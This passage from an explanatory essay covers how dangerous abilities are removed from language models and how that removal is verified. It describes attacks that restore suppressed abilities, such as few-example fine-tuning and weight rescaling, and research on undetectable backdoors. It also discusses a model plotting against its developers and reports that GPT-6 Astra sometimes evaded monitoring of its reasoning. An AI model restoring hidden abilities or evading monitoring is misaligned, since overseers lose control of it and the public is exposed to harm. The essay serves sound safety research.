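A developer can also discard or damage the old weights and train the model again. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Companies already use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that abilities hidden in the teacher can fail to pass to the student.

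The researchers began with a model that had learned English and Korean, and a teacher of the same design that had learned only English. They trained two students to give the same outputs as the teacher on text in both languages. One student started with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights. Both behaved almost exactly like the teacher after this training. When the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, however, the student that had started with the bilingual model's weights relearned the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the teacher.

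The likely reason is that distillation changes a weight only when the change brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's. The bilingual student could match the teacher by blocking its Korean ability near the output, and once the outputs matched, training did not require removing the rest of that ability. The random student started with no Korean ability, and it did not need to learn any to match the teacher.

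The same reasoning applies when the teacher still has a hidden ability. Suppose that the last step of a teacher's calculation is:

output = 0 × hidden answer

The output is always zero, but anyone with the teacher's weights can change the 0 to a 1 and recover the answer. A fresh student trained on the outputs sees only zeros, so it can match the teacher perfectly without calculating the hidden answer. If it learned part of that calculation anyway, the cause would have to be some other task.

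Lee and colleagues applied three ordinary unlearning methods and distilled each unlearned model, the teacher, into a fresh model, the student. One set of experiments targeted Korean, and a second targeted multiplication and division. The students relearned the removed ability much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. A student can learn any ability that still shows up in its teacher's outputs, and the weakest results came from a poor teacher that could still solve 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems and had fallen to 62 percent on addition and subtraction.

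Training a fresh student costs almost as much as pretraining a new model. To reduce this, the researchers reset the weights only partly:

starting weight = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weight + *α* × *β* × random number

*α* sets how much of the old model to discard, from *α* = 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to *α* = 1, which leaves nothing of it. *β* sets the size of the random numbers. Distillation then repairs the damage, using the unlearned model from before the damage as the teacher. The higher *α* is, the longer the repair takes and the more slowly the model relearns the unwanted ability. At the strongest settings, the result was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60 to 80 percent as much computation as that retraining. Developers had to label only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, because distillation can use unlabelled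 text.

Those figures come from models with around 100 million weights. A more realistic test used Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion weights, and hazardous knowledge from WMDP. A mild reset with *α* = 0.25 slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88 percent on average, and some competing methods balanced resistance to relearning and general performance equally well. The repair may have been too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining. For a company that already plans to distil a model, unlearning first adds little cost.

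### Comparing the methods

For each method, the table lists the most favourable result against fine-tuning. For removable experts, that result comes from the test in which the researchers fine-tuned the model after deleting the copies, because someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it.

| Method | When to apply it | What developers need beforehand | Best reported resistance | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
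| Filtering | Before pretraining | A way to recognise nearly all of the unwanted text | About 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, with 6.9 billion weights | Loses harmless text on related subjects |
| Suppression during pretraining | During pretraining | The same, plus clear examples to train against | 20 times as many tokens as filtering, but only 2.09 million in total | Some harm to related subjects; about 2% more computation |
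| Masking | During pretraining | Reliable labels for part of the text | As many tokens as strict filtering (92 million), with 254 million weights | 5–6% more computation |
| Removable experts | After pretraining, in mixture-of-experts models | Examples of hazardous and general text | Cybersecurity score of 36% after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 58% originally | A few points on general tests, more in related subjects |
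| Unlearning and distillation | After pretraining | A few labelled examples and a lot of general text | Equal to perfect filtering, in models of about 100 million weights | 60–80% of the cost of retraining; about 5% lower MMLU in a larger model |

The token counts are not comparable between studies because the studies set different targets. Overcoming a filter took 0.10 million tokens in *DETER* and 85 to 92 million in *Beyond Data Filtering*, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still resisted after about 300 million. *DETER* stopped when a model predicted PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model that had learned from educational web pages. A model might get there largely by picking up the style of medical papers. *Beyond Data Filtering* required the model to match one that had pretrained on the same kind of Wikipedia articles, and *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could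 answer questions. Showing that one method is stronger than another therefore requires testing both in the same experiment, with the same target and the same attacks.

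## Whether removal can be verified

A developer who publishes a model's weights would like to promise that a dangerous ability is gone and that nobody can easily restore it. Experiments alone cannot fully support that promise, because each one shows only what a few attacks achieved.

### An exact statement of the claim

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, write the claim as two conditions. In words, they are:

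loss of other abilities ≤ damage limit

highest score on the removed ability, over all allowed modifications and test formats ≤ threshold

The allowed modifications are all the changes an attacker could make to the weights within a stated budget, such as fine-tuning on up to 500 examples. The formats are different ways of asking for the same knowledge, such as open questions and yes-or-no questions. The verifier measures each score at the numerical precision people will use to run the model.

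The second condition concerns the highest score, so an average below the threshold is not enough to meet it. Suppose the threshold is 35 percent and testers combine three modifications with three formats, which gives nine scores. If eight of them average 28 percent and the ninth is 61 percent, the overall average is about 32 percent, but the claim is false because the ninth score exceeds the threshold.

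The damage limit rules out removing a capability by simply ruining the model. The budget is needed because someone with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch, as Proud and Fram point out, so no change to the weights can make recovery impossible.

The size of the budget determines what the claim implies about removal. If the budget is a hundredth of the training needed to teach the ability to a comparable model, the claim implies only that the relearning ratio is above 0.01. That may be useful tamper resistance, but the ability could still be suppressed rather than removed.

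### Test formats and numerical precision

Proud and Fram tested existing unlearning methods on public models with up to 8 billion weights. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, including geography facts and Perl programming. No method did all three of the following: remove the chosen ability, withstand attacks and leave related skills intact.

In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest answers and asked the restricted copies whether each one was correct. When the suggestions included the right answer, the copies picked it 90.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 96.2 percent for the unrestricted model.

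The facts were therefore still in the model, but an attacker would have gained little. The restricted copies chose correctly 83.7 percent of the time over all 159 questions, while taking the small model's most common suggestion would have scored 85.2 percent. The experiment does not show how well the trick would work for knowledge that small models lack.

The unlearning method RMU produced a similar gap. In the eight runs that edited a late layer, the models' accuracy at ranking the correct completion of a sentence fell to between 47 and 60 percent. When the researchers ranked the same candidates by the probability of a "yes", the correct answer came first every time. These models would have failed verification anyway, because the edits also damaged other abilities too much.

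The Perl experiments show how hard it can be to satisfy both conditions. When the researchers applied RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, the share of Perl problems it solved fell from 46 to 11 percent within six training steps, so a developer would have had little chance of stopping at the right moment. Editing a single layer lowered performance more gradually, and all five runs had a stopping point within the limits. But fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance in every run.

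Verifiers also need to test the published weights. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and publish in a 16-bit format, which can undo small changes much as 4-bit rounding undoes larger ones. Near 0.0123, for example, the 16-bit format used here stores values about 0.00006 apart, so a change of 0.00001 is lost when the developer saves the model.

Early in training with two unlearning methods, the drop in the probability of correct Perl code was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than in the 32-bit versions. A developer who tested only the 32-bit version would have overestimated how much of its Perl ability the published 16-bit model had lost.

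Lower precision can also hide a successful attack. An unlearned model regained some of its Perl ability after fine-tuning on eight examples at a very low learning rate, but running it in 16 bits erased an estimated 82 percent of the gain. When the learning rate was ten times higher, nearly all of the gain survived. Rounding to 16 bits is therefore no defence, especially since an attacker can keep the 32-bit weights. A verifier should check for removal in the published file and try attacks in both 16 and 32 bits.

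### Why failed attacks are weak evidence

The claim covers every modification within the budget, but testers can try only some of them, so the highest score they find may be lower than the highest score possible. Even a hundred failed attacks would not prove the claim, although a single successful one would refute it.

Proud and Fram trained three copies of a model to keep refusing even when someone disables the internal direction associated with refusal. Under that attack, these copies still refused at least 89 percent of the time, while three ordinary copies stopped refusing entirely. Eight steps of fine-tuning, an attack the special training was not designed for, then broke the refusals of all six.

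An attack can also fail because it is weak. Researchers can check for this by trying it on a model whose ability is known to be recoverable. Proud and Fram skipped a planned test of one removal method because their attacks could not restore even half of what ordinary RMU had removed, so another failure would have been little evidence that the method worked.

A second check is to compare a removal method with the same kind of edit made at random. Models edited with PISCES, which changes internal features linked to a concept, resisted recovery better than models edited with RMU. But when the researchers edited randomly chosen features in the same way, several of those models also resisted recovery, even though they had lost less to begin with. The resistance may have come from the type of edit rather than the choice of features, and Proud and Fram treat the result as inconclusive.

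Measurements inside a model have similar limits. In the autoencoder that Samanta and colleagues studied, a flexible probe found traces of a feature that a simpler probe had missed. In a version with a smoother output function, suppression shrank the feature's output to about a twentieth, but the output still distinguished inputs with the feature from those without it almost as well as before (an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.853). Someone who measured only the size of the output would have concluded that the feature was gone.

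### Certified removal of training examples

A mathematical guarantee can cover attacks that nobody has tried. The strongest one available concerns the influence of particular training examples. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, limit how much the range of models that removal could produce may differ from the range that training without the example could produce. For every set *S* of possible models, the guarantee requires:

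e^(−ε) ≤ P(removal produces a model in *S*) ÷ P(training without the example produces a model in *S*) ≤ e^ε

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. Suppose an observer initially thinks a model is equally likely to have gone through removal or never to have been trained on the example. The last column shows how confident the observer can become that the model went through removal, whatever method they use to inspect it.

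| ε | Range of the ratio | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.37 to 2.72 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.007 to 148 | 99.3% |

A looser version of the guarantee adds a small number, δ, to allow for a small chance that the limit fails. Guo and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 in several experiments.

The definition compares probabilities because it is not enough for two models to have similar weights. A model could have one weight that is exactly zero unless a certain example was in the training data. If removal shrinks that weight from 5 to 0.001, the model is nearly identical to one never trained on the example, but the nonzero weight still shows that the example was used.

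Guo and colleagues' method works for linear models whose error has the shape of a bowl, with a single lowest point. Removing an example shifts that point slightly. The method uses the slope and curvature of the bowl to jump close to the new lowest point in one step:

new weights = old weights + (inverse of the curvature × slope due to the removed example)

The jump usually misses slightly, and the error could reveal something about the example. The researchers therefore add enough randomness during the original training to hide these errors up to a fixed total. Each removal adds to the total, and once the limit is reached, the model must be retrained from scratch.

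In a test on photographs of scenes, the method allowed more than 10,000 removals before the model needed retraining. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for training. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 83.3 percent. The guarantee covered only a linear model that used image features from a network trained on public data.

Deep networks are harder because their error surface has many low points, and training without a given example could end at a different low point. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) lists only a handful of methods whose guarantees extend to such surfaces.

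Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would not show that an ability is gone. A model with one virology paper perfectly removed may still know virology from thousands of others. To remove the ability, a developer would have to remove every document that supports it, and O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter discarded far more documents than a method designed for occasional deletion requests could handle. Even if the developer removed them all, the model would resemble one trained on filtered data, and the guarantee would set no upper limit on its test scores because the model might infer some of the missing knowledge.

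### Auditing the result and the process

Sarmasarkar and colleagues developed a way to test claims about ε. The auditor randomly chooses half of a set of candidate batches, trains a model on them along with other data, and runs the unlearning algorithm on them. The auditor then tries to tell from the final model which batches it was trained on. If the guesses are reliably better than chance, ε must be above a certain value.

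They tried this on a small image classifier. Two methods with valid guarantees gave very low values. Continuing to train on the remaining data, a common shortcut with no guarantee, gave a value above 80, which is high enough that the formula guarantees almost nothing. The highest value, 142.5, came from a method whose proof assumes a bowl-shaped error. This classifier's error does not have that shape, so the proof did not apply.

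A low audit value is much weaker evidence than a high one. With one of the certified methods, the researchers chose settings that guaranteed only an ε of 100,000, which is no protection, and the audit still gave a value of about zero. Either the method removed far more than was guaranteed or the audit missed what remained. The audit also requires repeating training and unlearning dozens of times, which would be far too expensive for a large language model.

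Auditors who cannot repeat the training might inspect the finished weights or a log of how the developer produced them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that neither can prove that a particular example was absent. Training usually averages the updates from a batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. If two examples call for changes of 2 and 6 to a weight, the average is 4. Two others that call for 3 and 5 have the same average, so a dishonest developer could list them in the log instead.

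A real network has many weights, so the match is only approximate, but large batches make it closer. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For training steps that used a certain image, they searched random batches without that image for the closest match. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights differed from the originals by about 0.000001. An auditor has to tolerate some difference, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

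A company could therefore leave its model unchanged and produce a plausible log that omits the deleted example. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the process, and that an auditor has to verify which algorithm the company ran. Certified methods need the same check, because their guarantee holds only if the company used the method.

A model's weights determine its abilities, whatever data produced them, so a forged training log does not change how dangerous the model is. But a developer who relies on filtering needs to show what data went into the training, and cannot do so from the weights. Removing an entire subject from a log by forgery would presumably be much harder than removing one image, since few batches of ordinary text would produce the same updates as a batch of virology papers, but Thudi and colleagues did not test this.

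One proposal is verifiable computing, in which a company proves that it ran a particular calculation on particular data. This would not fully solve the problem, because the company could truthfully prove that it ran the calculation on examples it had chosen for the forgery. The auditor would also need some control over where the data came from.

Some researchers want a test that does not depend on the process. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and proposes testing for statistical independence instead. Such a test could help with privacy, but even perfect independence would not show how quickly an attacker could teach the model a dangerous ability again.

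### The same outputs but different relearning speeds

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's lack of information about a subject does not guarantee slow relearning. A toy model based on the paper's examples shows why. Its output is *a* × *b* × *x*, where *x* is 1 or −1, and the correct answer is *x*. In each row of the table, the model starts with *a* = 0, so its output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. It then takes one training step with a step size of 1.

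| Starting value of *b* | Output before training | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | *x*, which is correct |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 × *x* |
| 0 | 0 | 0, and further training changes nothing |

The gradient for *a* is proportional to *b*, so *b* controls how fast the model learns even though it has no effect on the output while *a* is zero.

The weights of a language model can be rescaled in a similar way. The attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, multiply numbers produced by "query" weights by numbers produced by "key" weights. If someone multiplies all the query weights by 8 and divides all the key weights by 8, these products and the model's answers stay the same. But plain gradient descent then effectively changes the keys 64 times as fast and the queries 64 times as slowly. The rescaling takes a single pass through these weights and needs no training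 data.

Rosati and colleagues tried this on the filtered and unfiltered 6.9-billion-weight models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned each on 1,172 of WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps and tested it on 100 others. The table gives results from three runs. The rescaling factor is the number they multiplied the query weights by.

| Model | Rescaling factor | Median steps to 60% on the training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, other questions |
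|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 (none) | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 (none) | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling let the filtered model learn the training questions about as quickly as the unfiltered one. It could also make the unfiltered model, which had lost no knowledge, learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance once one allows for rescaling.

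The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers tried to speed up the filtered model and slow down the unfiltered one, but they reported no attempt to speed up the unfiltered one. By their own argument, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each. The rescaled filtered model also remained 6 points behind the ordinary unfiltered model on questions outside the training set, though with only 100 questions that gap could be due to chance.

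The scores may also reflect something other than knowledge of biology, because a model can improve on these questions by learning to choose the longest answer. The attack was much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning on hazardous documents, and it used plain gradient descent. Rosati and colleagues note that other training algorithms need a separate analysis.

Their more general point is sound, and it affects the relearning ratio. In another experiment, they made BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, unlearn two categories of news. In one run, the model needed 280 steps to relearn them. Rescaling it by a factor of 32 reduced this to 25 steps without changing its outputs. A version that had never learned the task took about 75 steps on average. Rescaling would therefore lower the ratio from about 3.7, which means relearning is slower than learning from scratch, to 0.33, which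 means it is much faster. These figures are rough, because the comparison model was much worse at the other categories and the researchers did not rescale it.

A useful relearning ratio should therefore compare the fastest known way of restoring the ability with the fastest known way of teaching it, and testers should try rescaling in both cases. This matters less for the claim that filtering removes knowledge, since a filtered model's ratio is near 1 almost by definition. It matters more when a developer presents the number of steps or tokens needed for relearning as protection. The twentyfold advantage that Glarou and Jaggi reported for suppression during pretraining may be especially vulnerable to faster methods, since it consists entirely of slower relearning.

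### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find

Besides the traces that unlearning leaves by accident, a model could contain a behaviour that a dishonest developer hid on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that testers cannot always find such a behaviour. Unlike the undecidability result for programs, their proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

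"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that any model that sorts inputs into categories can have a hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find by trying inputs, unless the tester has a secret key. This rules out a general method of certifying a model just by trying inputs. The paper also proves that, for two simple types of network, the behaviour can stay hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. This second result does not cover the large language models in use today.

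A client who specifies the whole training procedure could have the developer prove that it followed that procedure. The client would also have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the random numbers, because doing so was enough to hide the behaviour in the simple networks. This helps much less when the client depends on the developer's expertise to design the training.

A behaviour can sometimes be removed without being detected. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Suppose a program that adds numbers is usually right but gets some pairs wrong. To add 17 and 25, a user can pick a random number, such as 9, and have the program calculate 17 + 9 and 25 − 9. The user then has it add the results, 26 and 16, which gives 42, the same as 17 + 25. By repeating this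 with other random numbers and taking the most common answer, the user can avoid most of the errors without finding out which pairs cause them.

The 2024 paper extends this idea to models whose task has a suitable mathematical structure, such as correct answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Its proofs depend on assumptions about the task but do not require trust in the model. Questions about virology have no known structure of this kind, so the method cannot yet remove virology knowledge from a chatbot. Training a new model on filtered data also avoids having to find the knowledge inside an old model, but it has no comparable proof.

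### Claims that developers can support now

Developers can currently support a limited claim that specifies the tests, budgets and type of access. For example, a developer might state that fine-tuning the published weights on up to 300 million tokens of listed biology papers never raised the score above 35 percent in any of three question formats. The developer would also list the training algorithms, learning rates, precisions and rescalings tried, report how much other abilities had declined, and show that the same attacks succeed on a model known to have the ability.

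The type of access affects how long such a claim remains useful. Users of a hosted model can send it prompts and perhaps use a fine-tuning service. If someone finds a better attack, the company can change or withdraw the model. Because a company cannot recall published weights, attackers can keep trying methods the testers did not have, so a claim about an open-weight model should include a date.

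Training records can support the part of the claim about data. Before training begins, the developer could give an auditor a digital fingerprint of the filtered data and the filter's code. The auditor could supply the random numbers, collect copies of the weights during training, and rerun randomly chosen steps. Records an outsider collects during training should be harder to forge than a log the developer hands over afterwards, but the auditor would still need to inspect the data for material the filter missed.

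Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning a finished model "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Their models were small and their targets harmless, but eight examples undid much of their cleanest edit. Filtering currently offers a better basis for a claim, because an auditor can check the data and because O'Brien and colleagues have published results for a much larger attack. The next useful test would combine that attack with Rosati and colleagues' rescaling, using the fastest versions of the filtered and unfiltered models.

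## What the software cases do and do not show about models

The software failures seem to support a simple policy for AI developers, which is to delete unwanted abilities instead of disabling them. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Something that is only disabled is still present.
2. Changes made for other reasons can bring it back.
3. While it is dormant, nobody tests it.
4. Deleting it would end the risk.
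5. Developers should therefore delete unwanted abilities rather than disable them.

All four premises were true of Power Peg, as long as deletion covered every server and every older version Knight might restore. Some premises fit models much better than others.

### Is a disabled ability still present?

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes that unlearning adds an inhibitor that blocks the forgotten answers in certain contexts, which would make an unlearned model much like a program with a feature flag. On this hypothesis, all the forgotten facts share the same inhibitor, so retraining the model on a few of them removes it and brings back the others too. This would explain Deeb and Roger's results with facts from a model's original training.

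There are exceptions, such as the invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught a model and then made it forget. They first reported that they could recover these too, but a reviewer helped them discover that their dataset gave some people two different birthdays, and the recovery failed after they corrected it. Roger (2024) accepted in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a blog post with a later correction, that unlearning seemed to have removed these facts from the weights.

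Abilities also come in degrees, unlike code. The function `old_price` is either in a build or not. Jin and colleagues' Qwen model scored lower on hazardous biology after each stage of removal, and no particular score marks the point where it lost the ability.

### What "latent" can mean

Even if presence comes in degrees, the word "latent" can be informative, because the effort needed to bring out an ability varies enormously and researchers have ways to measure it. If we ignore those differences, the word may seem to explain nothing, since any large network could learn virology from enough text, and so in a sense every general learner has every ability latently.

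Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the cost as the length of a computer program. They first consider the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task by itself, and then the shortest one that reaches it with the help of a model's weights. The difference is the information that the model holds about the task:

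information in the model = shortest program without the model − shortest program with the model

The program's length includes everything that someone has to add, whether a prompt, training examples or extra weights. A network with random weights could learn virology, but the program would have to contain most of the necessary information. A trained model that needs only a short prompt already contains nearly all of that information.

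The researchers tested models with 3 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, translation and following instructions. Programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough to get strong performance on some of these tasks. Models that had only been pretrained could also do well, but they typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores. Further training by the developers greatly reduced the program size needed.

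Suppressing an ability adds very little to the amount of data needed to elicit it. Eight short programs, probably a few kilobytes in total, were enough training data to restore at least half of the Perl ability that Proud and Fram had suppressed with their cleanest edits.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count how much a model absorbs during fine-tuning. A model's loss on an example, in bits, is the length of the message needed to tell it the right answer, so the loss is low when the model already expected that answer. They add up how far the loss on each example, just before the model trains on it, exceeds the final loss on new examples:

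excess description length = sum of (loss before training on each example − final loss)

Here are invented figures for two models that start out equally bad and both finish with a loss of 0.5 bits:

| Model | Loss on examples 1 to 5, in bits | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|
| Already has the ability | 4, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4 bits |
| Has to learn it | 4, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 1 | 10 bits |

An ordinary test before training could not tell these models apart, but the way their training proceeds can. Donoway and colleagues also explain why a single training example can improve performance so much. Possible replies to "What is 2 + 2?" include "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". If a model can already give all three, it needs only one example to learn which kind of reply the user wants.

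The type of training does not settle whether a model gained a new capability or already had it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own, while training with rewards may only strengthen behaviour it already had.

Both measures have limits. No method can calculate the length of the shortest possible program, so researchers who find a short one cannot show that it is the shortest. Excess description length, like the relearning ratio, depends on the training algorithm. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to set a length below which an ability counts as easily accessible. Calling an ability "latent" is therefore useful only with an estimate of how hard the ability is to access.

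### Do unrelated changes bring it back?

Knight moved Power Peg's counter and reused its flag for unrelated reasons. The nearest equivalent for models is rounding the weights. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* compared the weight changes made by three unlearning methods. SimNPO changed the weights two to four times as much as GradDiff did, and its effects were more likely to survive 4-bit rounding.

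The likeness is weaker for knowledge from a model's original training, since most of the clear recoveries there came from deliberate retraining.

Restrictions on models also have to work in far more situations than a flag does. Ten on-off flags have 1,024 combinations, and a team could test them all. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^5,000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens. Developers can test only a tiny sample and hope that the restriction generalises to the rest. Ordinary software has the same problem when it accepts free text, as Log4j did.

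### Does it go untested?

This premise fits models least well, because some developers deliberately test abilities that their released models withhold. They use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a test of running online influence campaigns. The helpful-only version remained well below the level needed to run such an operation by itself, while the fully trained model continued to refuse. Anthropic could therefore report the model's ability separately from its refusals. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 also includes the helpful-only version in this test.

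Testing serves a different purpose for models than for dormant code. Power Peg was dangerous because it no longer worked properly, and a test could have led Knight to repair it. Testing a model's ability to design pathogens does not make that ability safer, because it is dangerous when it works well, but developers can use the results to judge how much safety depends on restricting it.

A suppressed ability shares weights with abilities the model uses every day, so training that makes the model better at biology in general might also improve its hidden knowledge of pathogens. The developer should then worry more that an old restriction may be inadequate for the stronger model than that the ability will decay, as Power Peg did.

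### Would deletion end the risk?

Deleted code returns only if someone restores an old copy or writes the function again. A model can reacquire a missing ability in several ways, and this becomes easier as the model gets better at learning and reasoning.

Roger identifies two kinds of ability that removing information from a model cannot reliably take away. The first is using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose. For example, a model that helps students with hacking exercises can help a criminal with the same techniques. The second is any ability that relies on information the model can work out again or read in its prompt. Roger expects this second group to grow as models improve, and does not expect removal to reduce the danger from a radically superintelligent system.

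The other way to recover a capability is to retrain the model. Proud and Fram aim only to make recovery as hard as possible without damaging useful skills. Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery even in a model never trained on the dangerous material, if an attacker has substantially more data or computing power than their tests allowed.

A reader of Roger's post suggested that perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a "giant HP-shaped hole" in the model, which a little retraining would fill with the missing facts. Anyone using retraining as a test would then wrongly conclude that the facts had been there all along. Roger replied that such a hole would not inspire much confidence, because an attacker, or the model itself, might be able to use it to recover the facts. This seems right for preventing misuse, where how easily someone can recover the facts matters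 more than whether they were literally stored.

Deletion also has to be repeated for each new model. Once programmers delete a function from the source code, later builds will not contain it unless someone puts it back. But a company that trains its next model on new text from the web will teach it virology again unless it filters that text too. Deletion therefore makes an ability harder to get from one model at a time, which may be very valuable but does not end the risk.

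### The case for removal

In *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs*, Casper (2023) argues that an AI system for high-stakes use should have only the knowledge and abilities it needs for that use. An image generator, for example, does not need to be able to make fake pornography of real people. Developers can limit a system by keeping only what its intended tasks require or by removing particular abilities.

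Casper's main reason for removing dangerous abilities is that developers cannot foresee every way a model might fail. A filter works only on requests it classifies as dangerous, but if the model lacks the ability, nobody has to anticipate the wording of the request. The same reasoning favoured removing LDAP support from Log4j.

Casper also sets a demanding standard, under which a model without bioterrorism knowledge should fail a test on making new pathogens even if the test is in a rarely used language, the model has had a little fine-tuning, or the prompt includes related papers. The model should still pass a secondary-school biology exam. Models trained on filtered data come closest to this standard, but in O'Brien and colleagues' tests they could still use a paper supplied in the prompt.

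Roger is concerned with a model that might try to take control from its developers. Such a model would find it harder to threaten people with a biological weapon if it knew no virology, and harder to plan against its developers if it did not know who they were or what countermeasures they had. Roger considers these facts hard to rediscover. A model with enough time to think could probably work out other facts, such as known types of software vulnerability. Roger still recommends removing this knowledge if developers monitor the model's written reasoning, because they might see the model rediscovering it.

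That condition has become harder to rely on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. This weakens the argument for removing facts that a model could rediscover, but not the argument for removing facts that it could not.

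### The case against removal

Dangerous knowledge often has good uses. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic at first gave the model only to cybersecurity firms, so that they could fix software flaws before attackers found them. If Anthropic had deleted the ability to find those flaws, the firms would have lost it too. Roger accepts this and would exempt models that work on defence.

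Legitimate users also lose something when a company disables an ability. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's safeguards divert a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions to an older model. But a company can narrow an overly broad filter within days, whereas it might have to retrain a model to restore deleted knowledge.

Some commenters on Casper's post worried that a model needs harmful knowledge to protect itself. One compared a model trained only on harmless text to a rabbit that cannot defend itself against predators. The argument is persuasive for lying and manipulation, since a model that does not understand them would be easy to fool. It is less persuasive for laboratory techniques, because a model can recognise a request for a dangerous virus without knowing how to make one.

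Removal can also damage related skills. When Proud and Fram applied RMU to every layer of a model to remove its Perl ability, three of five runs did too much damage to Bash, another programming language, before they had removed enough Perl. They then added Bash to the material the training was supposed to preserve, but all five new runs still damaged Bash too much before removing enough Perl. Virology and vaccine research presumably overlap at least as much as Perl and Bash do, so removing a model's virology knowledge might also damage its ability in vaccine research.

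One solution would be to give each group of users a model with only the abilities it needs. This follows the security principle of least privilege, which gives people only the permissions their work requires. With data filtering, a company would have to train a separate model for every group. Roland and colleagues' removable modules produced five sets of abilities in a single training run, at a fifth of the cost. Until something like that works in the largest models, companies that want to serve both the public and specialists have a strong reason to keep the ability in the model and control access to it.

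### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether disabling is an acceptable alternative depends on who holds the weights. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had additional safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a few trusted partners. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI similarly blocked GPT-6 Astra from creating exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, but planned to give trusted users wider access.

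These latent capabilities resemble deactivated code in an airliner, and the mechanism that blocks them can be outside the model's weights, where users cannot change it.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters and account checks. The only safeguards that come with the download are changes to the weights, and the downloader can alter those too. A developer who is worried about an ability therefore has to remove it, accept the risk, or keep the weights private. Proud and Fram think open-weight models are not yet capable enough for removal to be critical, but they want better removal methods ready before that changes.

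Shankar and colleagues say the defence a model needs depends on what an attacker can do. Suppressing an answer is enough against someone who casually asks for it, but not against someone who searches systematically for a prompt that works. For hazardous knowledge, they require at least true forgetting. That is sensible for published weights but seems too strict for a hosted model, because the company can also watch for repeated attempts, close accounts and add new filters.

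Hosting does not remove the danger entirely, because someone could steal the weights and leave the model as exposed as an open-weight one. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra include stricter isolation and encrypted copies of the weights. A company that lets customers fine-tune its hosted models also gives up some control, though it can still inspect the training data and the results. Still, the software cases do not show that developers should always delete unwanted abilities from hosted models. That conclusion is much closer to being right for open-weight models with a seriously dangerous ability, although available removal methods may not be good enough to make publication safe.

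### Engineering habits that carry over

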